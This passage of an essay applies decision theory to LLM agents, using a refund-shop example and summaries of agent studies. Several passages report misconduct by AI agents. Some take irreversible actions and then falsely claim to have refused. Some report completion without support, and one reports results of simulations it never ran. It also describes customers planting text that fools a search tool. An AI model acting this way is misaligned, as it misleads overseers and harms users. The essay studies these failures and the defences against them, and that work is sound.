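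Romanchuk and Bondar's classes wouldn't catch this, because they treat a search engine as an observer, so all five pages would pass as observations. But the experiments support their more general idea of attaching an explicit label to a claim. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it recognized the weak or circular origin of 97 of 100 claims. When it had to answer from its own written summary, without the pages, it called 76 of the 100 claims established. Adding its label to the summary reduced this to 3. However, models also follow wrong labels. A deliberately poor labeler wrongly marked 41 of the 100 claims as independent. When four models each answered from those 41 labels, they called the claim established in 159 of 164 cases.

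The useful label identifies where each claim came from, because claims in a single document can have different sources. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that two articles can share a measurement for one claim and have independent evidence for another. In the refund case, the shop's record and the customer's confirmation email may both take the purchase date from one database entry, while the courier's scan gives separate evidence of delivery. The agent should then treat the record and the email as one piece of evidence for the date, and count the scan separately.

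### Five questions about an answer

Before relying on a tool's answer, an agent or its developer can check five things.

| Question | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| What is the source, and what did it observe? | The record holds what a clerk entered, and the second model has only read the messages |
| How often is it wrong in cases like this one? | The record is right for 95% of ordinary orders and 70% of gifts |
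| How old is the information? | A copy made last night will not show a refund paid this morning |
| Does it share an origin with evidence already counted? | The confirmation email repeats the record's purchase date |
| Could somebody have planted the text? | The customer may be able to write in the "notes" field |

The error rate has to be measured separately for each possible correct answer. In a shop where 70% of customers are eligible, a model that always outputs "eligible" is right 70% of the time, but it outputs "eligible" just as often for ineligible customers as for eligible ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the output should not change the agent's estimate of whether a customer is eligible.

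An overall average can hide how much accuracy falls as a record ages. If the record is right 90% of the time when it is fresh but 75% of the time when it is a week old, a week-old "eligible" raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.875 instead of 0.95. The agent would then need a fresh copy to meet the shop's 0.9 rule.

Planted text makes even a well-measured error rate unreliable, because the people who plant it are the ones who should get a "no". Suppose a fifth of ineligible customers learn to write something in the notes field that makes the search return "eligible" every time. The share of ineligible customers who get an "eligible" result then rises from 10% to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3.2, and the probability that a customer with an "eligible" result is eligible falls from 0.95 to 0.88. If all ineligible customers learn the trick, an "eligible"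 result is no longer evidence of eligibility. A harness can reduce the risk by keeping text that customers write separate from fields that only staff can change.

To answer these questions later, the shop needs more than the tool's reply. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording which tool the agent called, the inputs it sent, what the tool returned, and which later steps used the result. The inputs matter because if the agent sends the wrong account number, an accurate database will return an accurate answer about the wrong customer. If the shop discovers that last night's copy of the record was faulty, it can use the log to find which refunds relied on that copy.

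## Deciding when to keep searching, ask a person or act

An agent can weigh every tool result correctly and still search for too long or act too early. The calculations so far have assumed that the tools work, but when a search returns nothing useful, that is also some evidence that the source is broken.

### When to give up on a source

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the refund agent's search tool is broken. A broken tool returns only useless results. A working one returns a useless result half the time, for instance because the agent chose poor search words. Each useless result is therefore twice as likely from a broken tool, so it doubles the odds that the tool is broken, from 1:4 at the start to 1:2 after one useless result and 8:1 after five.

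| Useless results in a row | Chance the tool is broken | Chance the next search helps | Value of the next search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.4 |

The last column assumes that a useful result is worth 6.7, the value of the record search in the earlier calculation. If a search costs 0.5, the agent should try again after four useless results and stop after five. If it costs 2, the agent should stop after two. The agent needs to look only one search ahead, because the value of the next search falls with each useless result. The doubling also assumes that each search is a fresh attempt. An agent that repeats a query and gets the same page learns almost nothing new about the tool.

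The answer changes if a broken tool can recover. Suppose it has a 20% chance of recovering before each new search. After five useless results, the chance that it was broken is then 63% instead of 89%, and the next search has a 25% chance of helping instead of 6%. The chance that the next search helps never drops below 20%, however many useless results come in a row, so a search with a penalty of 0.5 stays worth making. If a working tool can also break down, an old useful result is weak evidence that the tool works now. A sensible agent would then count the useless results since the last useful one rather than the overall total.

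### Judging a source useless and using it anyway

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents stop for this reason. They gave each agent HotpotQA questions, a small knowledge base for each question, and eight actions in which to search and answer. They simulated failures by replacing a search result with a paragraph from another question's knowledge base. In the six patterns they tested, the source never failed, always failed, recovered after one, two or three failures, or broke down from the third result on. Neither always leaving the source nor never leaving it is right for all six.

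After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent on the copy whether the result had been useful. The agent never saw this question again, so it could not affect what the agent did next. Every agent whose judgments they recorded called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of the models also recognized good results, calling a supporting paragraph useful 77–98% of the time when they first found it. (Qwen2.5-7B managed only 57%.)

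But the agents rarely acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292. The others mostly searched until they ran out of actions, which counted as a wrong answer. When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer from memory at that point, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, though it answered only one of them without being forced.

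An agent that does stop after many useless results may simply be stopping late. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues compared histories at the same step:

Δ = P(answers, if it judged every result so far useless) − P(answers, if it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful).

The time-matched contrast, Δ, compares an agent's readiness to answer after two histories of the same length. For example, an agent might have judged all five of its results useless in one history, but in the other judged the second useful and the next three useless. An agent that counts useless results should be readier to answer in the first history, which would make Δ positive. An agent that answers at a fixed step or waits for the deadline is equally ready in both, so its Δ is zero. The more obvious comparison, between histories with four or five failures and those with one or two, cannot rule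 out that the agent is only tracking how many steps have passed. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action scored +0.50 on that comparison and zero on Δ.

The four open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, had contrasts between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative value may not indicate a problem, since an agent that has found something useful has a good reason to answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of earlier useful results from the effect of the current run of useless ones. For the three smaller models, each further judgment that a result was useless lowered the chance of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02.

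Mistaken optimism doesn't explain the results either. The researchers asked the three smaller models how likely they were to succeed by continuing and by answering at once. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, while Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates made answering the better choice.

### Telling the agent to stop and making it stop

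The basic instructions in this experiment mentioned neither the limit of eight actions nor the penalty for not answering, so continuing to search may have seemed reasonable. Zhang and colleagues tested fuller instructions. When told it could answer from memory, Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but on 55% of the questions where the source would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result. Stating the limit made the smaller models answer, mostly on the last action allowed. A rule to stop after five useless results in a row had a partial effect on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, while the other two open models answered early regardless of what they had judged. Showing the smaller models their running count of useless results didn't make them stop based on it.

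The alternative was to let the harness apply the rule. After the agent judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed every action except answering. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly, averaged over the six failure patterns.

| Model | No help | Limit stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced | Limit stated, rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 20.6% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
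| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 26.7% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 43.9% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 52.6% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

Stating the limit worked about as well as enforcing the rule, and much better for Qwen2.5-7B, which tends to answer too early. But when the limit was doubled to 16 actions, the smaller models that were told the limit typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth when a source was failing. They made about twice as many calls, with no gain in accuracy. Under the enforced rule, the stopping point did not change. A developer with a tight limit and free calls could therefore just state the limit, while one who pays for calls has a reason to enforce a rule.

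The case against prompts is less clear for Claude Haiku 4.5. On 200 questions, it got 51.8% right without help and 61.1% under the enforced rule. With a prompt that set a penalty of 0.05 points per call, it got 66.3%, but it stopped at about the same point regardless of the evidence. Part of the prompt's lead may come from a fix for badly formatted replies, which the earlier runs lacked.

Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception to these results. Unaided, it answered on 69 of 100 questions with a failing source, and was more likely to answer after a longer run of failures at the same step (a difference of 0.12). Still, the enforced rule was triggered on 65 questions, and the unaided model had run out of actions on 29 of them. Enforcing the rule raised its accuracy on a failing source from 40% to 51%, but the average gain over all six patterns was 2.2 points, which could be chance. Newer models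 may well do better still.

The threshold of five also suited the experiment, in which sources recovered after three failures at most. When a source instead recovered after five, the enforced rule made the agent quit just before the source recovered, and accuracy fell from 41.0% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 42.7% to 29.0% for Qwen3-32B. A developer would have to set the threshold from records of how often a particular tool fails and how long it stays down.

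An agent that gives up on one source can try another instead of guessing. In another test, the agents had a slower, costlier backup search that always worked. When the main search failed throughout, Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B did so on only 17% and answered 5% of questions correctly. Disabling the main search after five useless results raised Llama's accuracy to 22%.

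Agents also stop too soon and report success. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes that the harness accept "complete" only with a certificate that ties each required claim to a recorded tool result and lets a program recompute the claimed value. In a test on invented tasks with deliberate faults, this let through none of 288 unsupported completions, while an existing critic let through 252. The certificate shows only that the record supports the claim, so if the record is wrong, the agent will still stop with a wrong answer.

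### Trying every option from the same point

Logs of past runs show what followed the action an agent took, but not what would have followed the others. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, got around this by saving a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and trying every permitted kind of action from each. There were four kinds: ask the user, search, make a change that can be undone, or make one that cannot. They forced the chosen kind for one turn, let the agent carry on by itself, and recorded the result. This gave 3,115 outcomes, each scored as

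utility = success − λ × interaction cost − η × critical errors.

A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorization. The weights λ and η determine how much the other two terms count against success, and the researchers set both to 1. They trained a small model, SURE-Act, to predict the three terms for each action and pick the action with the best total. SURE-Act directs the agent until it proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, and then the agent finishes on its own.

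On 89 families of tasks that SURE-Act had not seen, it raised the score on the benchmark's 0-to-1 scale by 0.058 for Qwen3-4B, 0.022 for Qwen3-8B and 0.025 for Qwen3-14B. Allowing for the similarity of tasks within a family, the 95% intervals were −0.006 to 0.130 for the 4B model and −0.021 to 0.066 for the 8B model. Both include zero, so SURE-Act may not help on new kinds of tasks. The paper gives no such interval for the 14B model. SURE-Act beat a decision rule adapted from Calibrate-Then-Act by 0.144, with an interval well above zero. But the adapted rule overrode the agent at every step, and overriding often seems harmful in itself, since SURE-Act scored 0.071 below the unmodified agent on the development tasks when it never handed back control.

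SURE-Act probably did not learn much about when to ask. It chose to ask at only 0.36% of decision points. In 24 matched pairs of cases, the researchers moved a missing fact from the environment, where a search would find it, to the user's private knowledge, so that the agent could get it only by asking. SURE-Act preferred searching every time. The training data were also noisy, since repeating the procedure changed the best action at 345 of 725 points.

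Critical errors increased in every evaluation that reported them separately. This may be partly due to how the outcomes were collected. Errors followed about 3% to 5% of forced actions of every kind, including searches, because the agent could still make an unauthorized change on its next turn. It is therefore hard to tell from these data how dangerous it is to commit now.

### How the weights change the choice

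Setting both weights to 1 is a judgment that a critical error is exactly as bad as failing the task. An action that raises the success rate by three percentage points and the critical-error rate by two would then count as an improvement, but with η = 2 it would not.

Suppose the refund agent has these estimates, all invented:

| Action | Chance of success | Interaction cost | Chance of a critical error |
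|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Search the record | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Issue the refund now | 0.70 | 0 | 0.15 |

The best action then depends on the weights:

| Weights | Ask | Search | Issue | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, η = 1 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Search |
| λ = 1, η = 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.05 | Ask |
| λ = 2, η = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.67 | Issue |

The customer and the tools were the same in every row. An agent with perfect estimates could still do the wrong thing for a particular shop if somebody chose the weights carelessly. Liu and colleagues report that halving or doubling either weight changed SURE-Act's performance by less than 0.004, which is within measurement error. This is probably because SURE-Act rarely did anything except search or make a reversible change, and it doesn't show that the weights are unimportant.

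### When a question is worth a person's time

Asking a person a question is like making any other observation, except that it also burdens that person. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) credits Paek and Horvitz with using expected utility in 2000 to choose between acting and asking in dialogue systems. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues had language models estimate the value of each question. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, generates the possible answers to each question, and re-estimates the probabilities given each answer. It asks the most valuable question if that question's value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise acts.

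They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping from a vague request. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal, so the agent had a reason to ask more questions when diagnosing. The alternative methods included asking a set number of questions and asking until the model was confident enough. The table compares the method with the best-tuned alternative for Gemini on the two guessing tasks combined.

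| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for asking a question was small, the method outperformed alternatives that the researchers had tuned separately for each penalty. It did worse than them at the two highest penalties, and at 0.20 the best policy was to ask nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities should never do worse on average than one that asks nothing, since it can always choose not to ask. So the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues did find its probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals.

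They also apply the same penalty to the tenth question as to the first, which they describe as a simplification. Real customers lose patience, so a shop could increase the penalty with each question without changing the rest of the method.

Some questions aren't worth asking, even when asking is easy. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* that an agent should act without asking if one action is acceptable whichever preference the user turns out to have. If the shop refunds unworn shoes whether they were too big or too small, the agent needn't ask which. The models they tested could often tell when a request needed clarifying, but still interrupted the user when an acceptable action was available.

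Other questions should go to a tool rather than a person. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes an airline agent that asks a passenger for a ticket number it could have looked up. Of the cases it classified, 89.1% called for checking the world and 10.9% for asking the user. The proportions would differ elsewhere, but an agent that asks a person whenever it is unsure will often ask for information in its own database.

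The best test of whether agents ask useful questions is Ask2Decide, which Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built from 43 planning tasks such as routing vans and assigning nurses. An "operator" knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, for example that one van must be back by 10:00. Optimization software calculates how much each fact matters by finding the plan that is safest for someone who doesn't know it:

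regret = smallest possible value, over all plans, of the larger of [loss if the fact holds] and [loss if it doesn't].

If the same plan is best either way, the regret is zero. In a candy-making task, correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so the planner gains nothing by asking about it. Correcting the price of maltose does change the best recipe. This measure is based on the worst case and doesn't account for how likely a fact is, so a fact with high regret could still be too improbable to ask about.

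Tang and colleagues also added "twins", facts that look just as important as the relevant ones but don't change the best plan. They recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator, and used the recordings to build a simulated operator that answers similarly. Four models then worked through all the tasks.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible to carry out | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
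|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. So they could mostly solve the problems when given the facts, but didn't find those facts on their own. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on average and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins, which is no better than asking at random. This result is stronger evidence about current agents than most of the experiments above, because GPT-6.1 Sol is a recent model.

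The operator answers only questions about specific objects, though. It gives no useful answer to "Is there anything else I should know?", which might be the best question to ask in a real office. This rule makes the benchmark harder than ordinary work, but it tests whether an agent can work out for itself what it needs to know. Tang and colleagues suggest that an agent could use its own planning software to rank questions, by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the best plan changes.

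### Actions that the agent cannot take back

If the user can easily correct a mistake, acting first may reveal what they want with less effort than asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes later corrections in its value-of-information calculation. Its method satisfied users' preferences 56–59% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

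An agent needs more evidence before an irreversible action because it can't avoid the loss afterwards, as the refund case shows. When the payment is final, a wrongful refund costs 30, and the agent should grant a refund only if the probability of eligibility is above 0.6. Suppose the shop can instead cancel any wrongful refund for a total cost of 2. Granting is then worth 10p − 2(1 − p) and refusing is still worth −10p, so the agent should grant whenever p is above 0.09. At its starting estimate of 0.7, searching the record first has no value, because even a result of "not eligible" leaves the probability at 0.21 and the agent would grant anyway. The same search was worth 6.7 when the payment was final.

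That calculation assumes someone always notices the mistake. If the shop catches only half of its wrongful refunds, the average loss is 16 and the threshold rises to 0.44. People don't reliably supply the correction, either. In the Ask2Decide sessions, 43% of replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have fixed it.

An early irreversible step can also close off later choices. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that any assessment of the step should therefore include everything that follows from it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither undo nor compensate for. It argues that better planning cannot make an action easier to undo, so developers have to change the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel. This is right once the agent has acted, but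 a better planner can often put the irreversible step last.

Handing a case to a person also works best before that step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the rule that an agent should defer when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. At an estimate of 0.7, the refund agent expects to fall short of the best decision by 9. If an employee would fall short by 1.5 and the employee's time costs 4, the total is only 5.5, so the agent should hand over the case. Once the record shows "eligible", the agent's expected shortfall drops to about 1.4. That is less than the employee's time alone would cost, so the agent should go ahead.

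Holding back can also be risky. If the customer's right to a refund expires tonight, refusing or waiting may be as final as paying. The agent should compare what each option, including doing nothing, would rule out.

Current agents sometimes act first and raise doubts or refuse afterwards. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose search results could be incomplete. In one setting, in 63% of the cases where Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with a cancellation, its final message mentioned another possible match after the cancellation had gone through. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

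The harness can block a destructive tool call until the agent cites evidence for it or the user confirms it again. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damaged correct work after a user falsely accused them of a mistake. Blocking calls this way reduced unnecessary "corrections" by about 72%. More agents confessed to mistakes they hadn't made with the block than with a written rule about evidence, but the block stopped many of them from acting on the confession.

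### Who should set the weights

The people who bear the losses should have the main say in how much weight each loss gets, so the shop should have the main say about money it might lose. A developer's default weight of 1 has no special authority, and a model told only to "be careful" has to make up a weight.

The shop is a less reliable judge of what the customer's time is worth. A needless question costs the shop almost nothing, and may save it money if customers give up, so the agent may ask too many questions if the shop alone sets λ. Customers should at least be able to decline a question and have the agent decide with the information it already has, as Dong and colleagues recommend. Where a mistake could harm someone other than the shop or the customer, the law may have to set a minimum for η.

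Some requirements should be strict rules rather than weights in a score. SURE-Act subtracts a penalty when the agent acts without authorization, so a large enough gain in success can outweigh it. If a manager must approve refunds above $500, the harness should block any such refund until the manager approves it.

A shop can set the remaining weights by answering concrete questions. For example, if the owner would rather ask customers 100 needless questions than pay one wrongful refund, which costs 30, then the weight of a needless question is less than 0.3. If that seems too low for a customer who has already answered four questions, the weight should rise with each question.

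## Checking whether decision theory fits the system

The refund agent's arithmetic depends on the agent having probabilities and payoffs and combining them as expected utility theory recommends. "Decision theory applies to language-model agents" can mean three things. As a description, it means that agents already behave as if they were maximizing expected utility. As a norm, it means that they ought to behave that way. As a design method, it means that a developer can use the theory to build a better agent, for instance by putting the arithmetic in a controller outside the model.

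Evidence that decision theory describes a model poorly isn't necessarily evidence against using it as a norm or a design method. Most people can't multiply six-digit numbers in their heads, but multiplication is still correct, and engineers still build calculators. Likewise, if a model's probabilities don't add up to 1, that counts against the description but may strengthen the case for a controller. It counts against the design only if the controller needs something the model can't provide, such as a usable estimate.

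### What the axioms prove

The best-known argument for expected utility starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against the theory, uses its four standard axioms. For any lotteries L, M and N:

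- Completeness: the agent prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a 30% chance of L to a 30% chance of M when the other 70% leads to N in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

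The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when Σ P_L(x) × u(x) ≥ Σ P_M(x) × u(x),

where the sums run over the possible outcomes x. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

Continuity also gives us a way to find the utilities. We can set the shop's best outcome, a correct refund, at +10 and its worst, a wrongful refund, at −30. We then ask the owner what chance of the best outcome would make a gamble between these two as good as a certain wrongful refusal. If the owner says 0.5, a wrongful refusal has a utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10, as in the shop's table. If the owner says 0.75 for a correct refusal, the utility of that outcome is 0.

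The theorem doesn't show that the agent calculates anything, since a utility function can summarize the choices of a system that contains no such function. It also doesn't show that anyone ought to obey the axioms. The usual argument for obeying them is that people who break them can lose money. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage later used more axioms to derive both beliefs and utilities from an agent's choices.

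### A money pump, and Thornley's objection

Suppose a shop's purchasing agent has to choose among three suppliers of address data. Its instructions are to compare them two at a time and prefer the one that is better on most of three criteria.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Accuracy | C | A | B |

A beats B on price and accuracy, B beats C on price and speed, and C beats A on speed and accuracy. This reasonable-sounding instruction therefore produces cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity. If the agent will pay $1 for each improvement, it pays to switch from A to C, then from C to B, then from B back to A. It now has the supplier it started with and $3 less, and it loses another $3 each time it repeats the cycle, a pattern philosophers call a money pump.

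An agent that looks ahead might refuse the first switch. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson constructs money pumps that exploit even these agents, given further assumptions about how they plan.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that agents are liable to follow dominated strategies unless they maximize expected utility, though writers on AI safety had cited results like these as proof. A strategy is dominated if it leaves the agent worse off by its own standards than another it could have followed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms, not that an agent that violates them can be exploited. Money-pump arguments do concern exploitation, but they rely on further premises, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails.

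Suppose an agent is choosing a new returns process for a shop. Plan A saves the shop $500 a month, plan A+ is the same but saves $510, and plan B saves nothing but shortens customers' waits by a day. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. Its preferences are incomplete, because if it considered A and B equally good, the extra $10 would make it prefer A+ to B. The agent could swap A+ for B and then B for A, finding each swap acceptable but losing $10 a month overall. It can avoid this loss, and keep its incomplete preferences, by never choosing an option worse than one it turned down earlier. After giving up A+ for B, it would then refuse to swap B for A.

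One reply is that an agent following this rule has in effect completed its preferences, because it now acts as if it preferred B to A. Thornley's defenders can answer that the agent's behavior depends on its history, since it could have accepted A if it had started with B and never had the option of A+.

John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which every member has a veto. Here one member would care about money and another about waiting times. Both might gain from a deal in which each accepts some swaps it dislikes in return for others it likes more, and an agent that can bind itself to such deals will tend to develop complete preferences. This is a reason to expect some agents to become more like expected utility maximizers, but only if they resemble such a committee and can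 keep their bargains.

To follow Thornley's rule, a language-model agent has to remember which options it turned down. If the harness shortens the history and drops the record of the agent rejecting A+, the agent may accept A. A developer could fix this by storing rejected options outside the context.

Thornley seems to be right about the theorems. The purchasing agent's cycle is still a fault on any view, but it is much less clear what is wrong with having no preference between a cheaper service and a faster one. The dispute hardly matters for the refund agent, because a shop that has filled in a table of payoffs has already settled the comparisons it needs. Coherence also isn't enough for good decisions, since an agent that refuses every customer can satisfy all four axioms.

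### Whether a model's beliefs hold together

A coherent agent can't expect new evidence to move its credence in a particular direction. Before the refund agent searches the record, its credence that the customer is eligible is 0.7. There is a 0.66 chance that the search will raise it to 0.955 and a 0.34 chance that it will lower it to 0.206. The average is

0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.206 = 0.70.

If the average were 0.8, the agent would already have reason to move to 0.8 without searching. A sequence with this property is a martingale, which means its expected next value always equals its present one.

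*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) turns this into a test. In its example, 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial have reported results, and a company asks a model to invent the other 50 results one by one. Invented results carry no new information about the drug, so the model's prediction for the hundredth patient, averaged over many invented sequences, should match its prediction for the fifty-first. If the two differ, the model has learned from data it made up, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

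Falck and colleagues had models continue sequences of coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and invented records of symptoms and diseases. After seeing 50 flips, most models stayed within the expected range over the next 25, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models continued for 100 flips instead of 25. On the bell-curve numbers, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the medical records. Falck and colleagues concluded that models don't learn from examples in their context in a Bayesian way. But these are old models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3, and they had to continue each sequence without reasoning about it first.

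More recent work suggests that both reasoning and the ability to see earlier answers make a large difference. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring at least 90% on a review site and the same film scoring at least 95%. The second can't be more likely than the first. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules of probability more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When they used one chat for all the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma-4-31B failed in only one of 30 scenarios.

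Filbry and colleagues also tested how models update their beliefs. In an invented world, a model had to identify a protein from up to six experiments, and the prompt stated every probability it needed. Without reasoning, each of the five models tested ended up giving the true answer, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, recent models updated almost exactly as the ideal agent did. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it had a tool for running code, it wrote the simulation correctly and matched the ideal agent. Whether a model updates like a Bayesian agent can therefore depend on whether its harness lets it run code.

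Coherence is still fragile when each question is asked separately. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found strong evidence of incoherence in forecasts of next-day asset returns when the prompt asked about one event at a time. Extra information, such as a headline, could make it worse, and averaging several answers helped only modestly. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question again, which is an easier test, but that models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often do. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its own refund cases would therefore be wise to recheck the model's consistency afterwards.

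An agent's probabilities also have to match its actions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease, and in a separate chat asked what to do. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 40% probability of disease but orders tests for only one group, and a larger share of that group turns out to be ill. The model's action then reflects information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found such gaps in all four medical settings, though the gaps were small for the strongest models.

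Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, went further and asked whether a single number per case could predict all of a model's probability estimates and decisions about that case. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, three asking for a probability and 13 for a decision. They inferred a hidden degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order.

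Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. Acting when the probability is above one third is the same as accepting a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, or treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder show, came closest to using the instructed threshold in every version. This is good evidence that expected utility roughly describes strong models on short problems with two possible answers, but weaker evidence about an agent forty tool calls into a task.

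A model's beliefs also depend partly on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times and then asked for probabilities. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. The question "what does the model believe?" may therefore have no single answer unless the context is specified. Developers can avoid some of this variation by storing the current probability explicitly, so that the model doesn't have to reconstruct it in a new chat.

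### When an agent treats its own actions as evidence

A tool-using agent constantly reads text that it wrote itself. *Shaking the Foundations* (2021), by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, shows why this can mislead a model that learned by imitation. The model has to treat its own actions as interventions and everything else as observations.

Suppose the shop trains a model on transcripts of its clerks at work. The clerks could see a screen that showed whether each customer was eligible, but the transcripts don't include that screen. The clerks wrote "approved" for 95% of eligible customers and 5% of ineligible ones. With 70% of customers eligible, they wrote it in

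0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

of all cases. In a clerk's transcript the word is strong evidence, since

P(eligible | "approved") = 0.665 / 0.68 = 0.98.

A model that has learned to imitate the clerks also writes "approved" 68% of the time, but it has never seen the screen. Its choice is in effect the toss of a weighted coin, so the probability of eligibility remains at

P(eligible | do("approved")) = 0.7,

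where "do" marks an intervention. The trouble is that the model learned to continue transcripts in which a clerk had written the word. If it carries on in the same way, it will treat its own guess as a clerk's informed decision and put the probability at 0.98. That is enough to pass the shop's 0.9 rule for automatic refunds.

The mistake also distorts what the model learns from its tools. Suppose it now searches the record, which is right 90% of the time, and the result is "not eligible". Starting from 0.7, the probability should fall to 0.21, and the agent should refuse. Starting from 0.98, it falls only to 0.83. That is too low for an automatic refund, but granting still looks like the better choice because the break-even point is 0.6.

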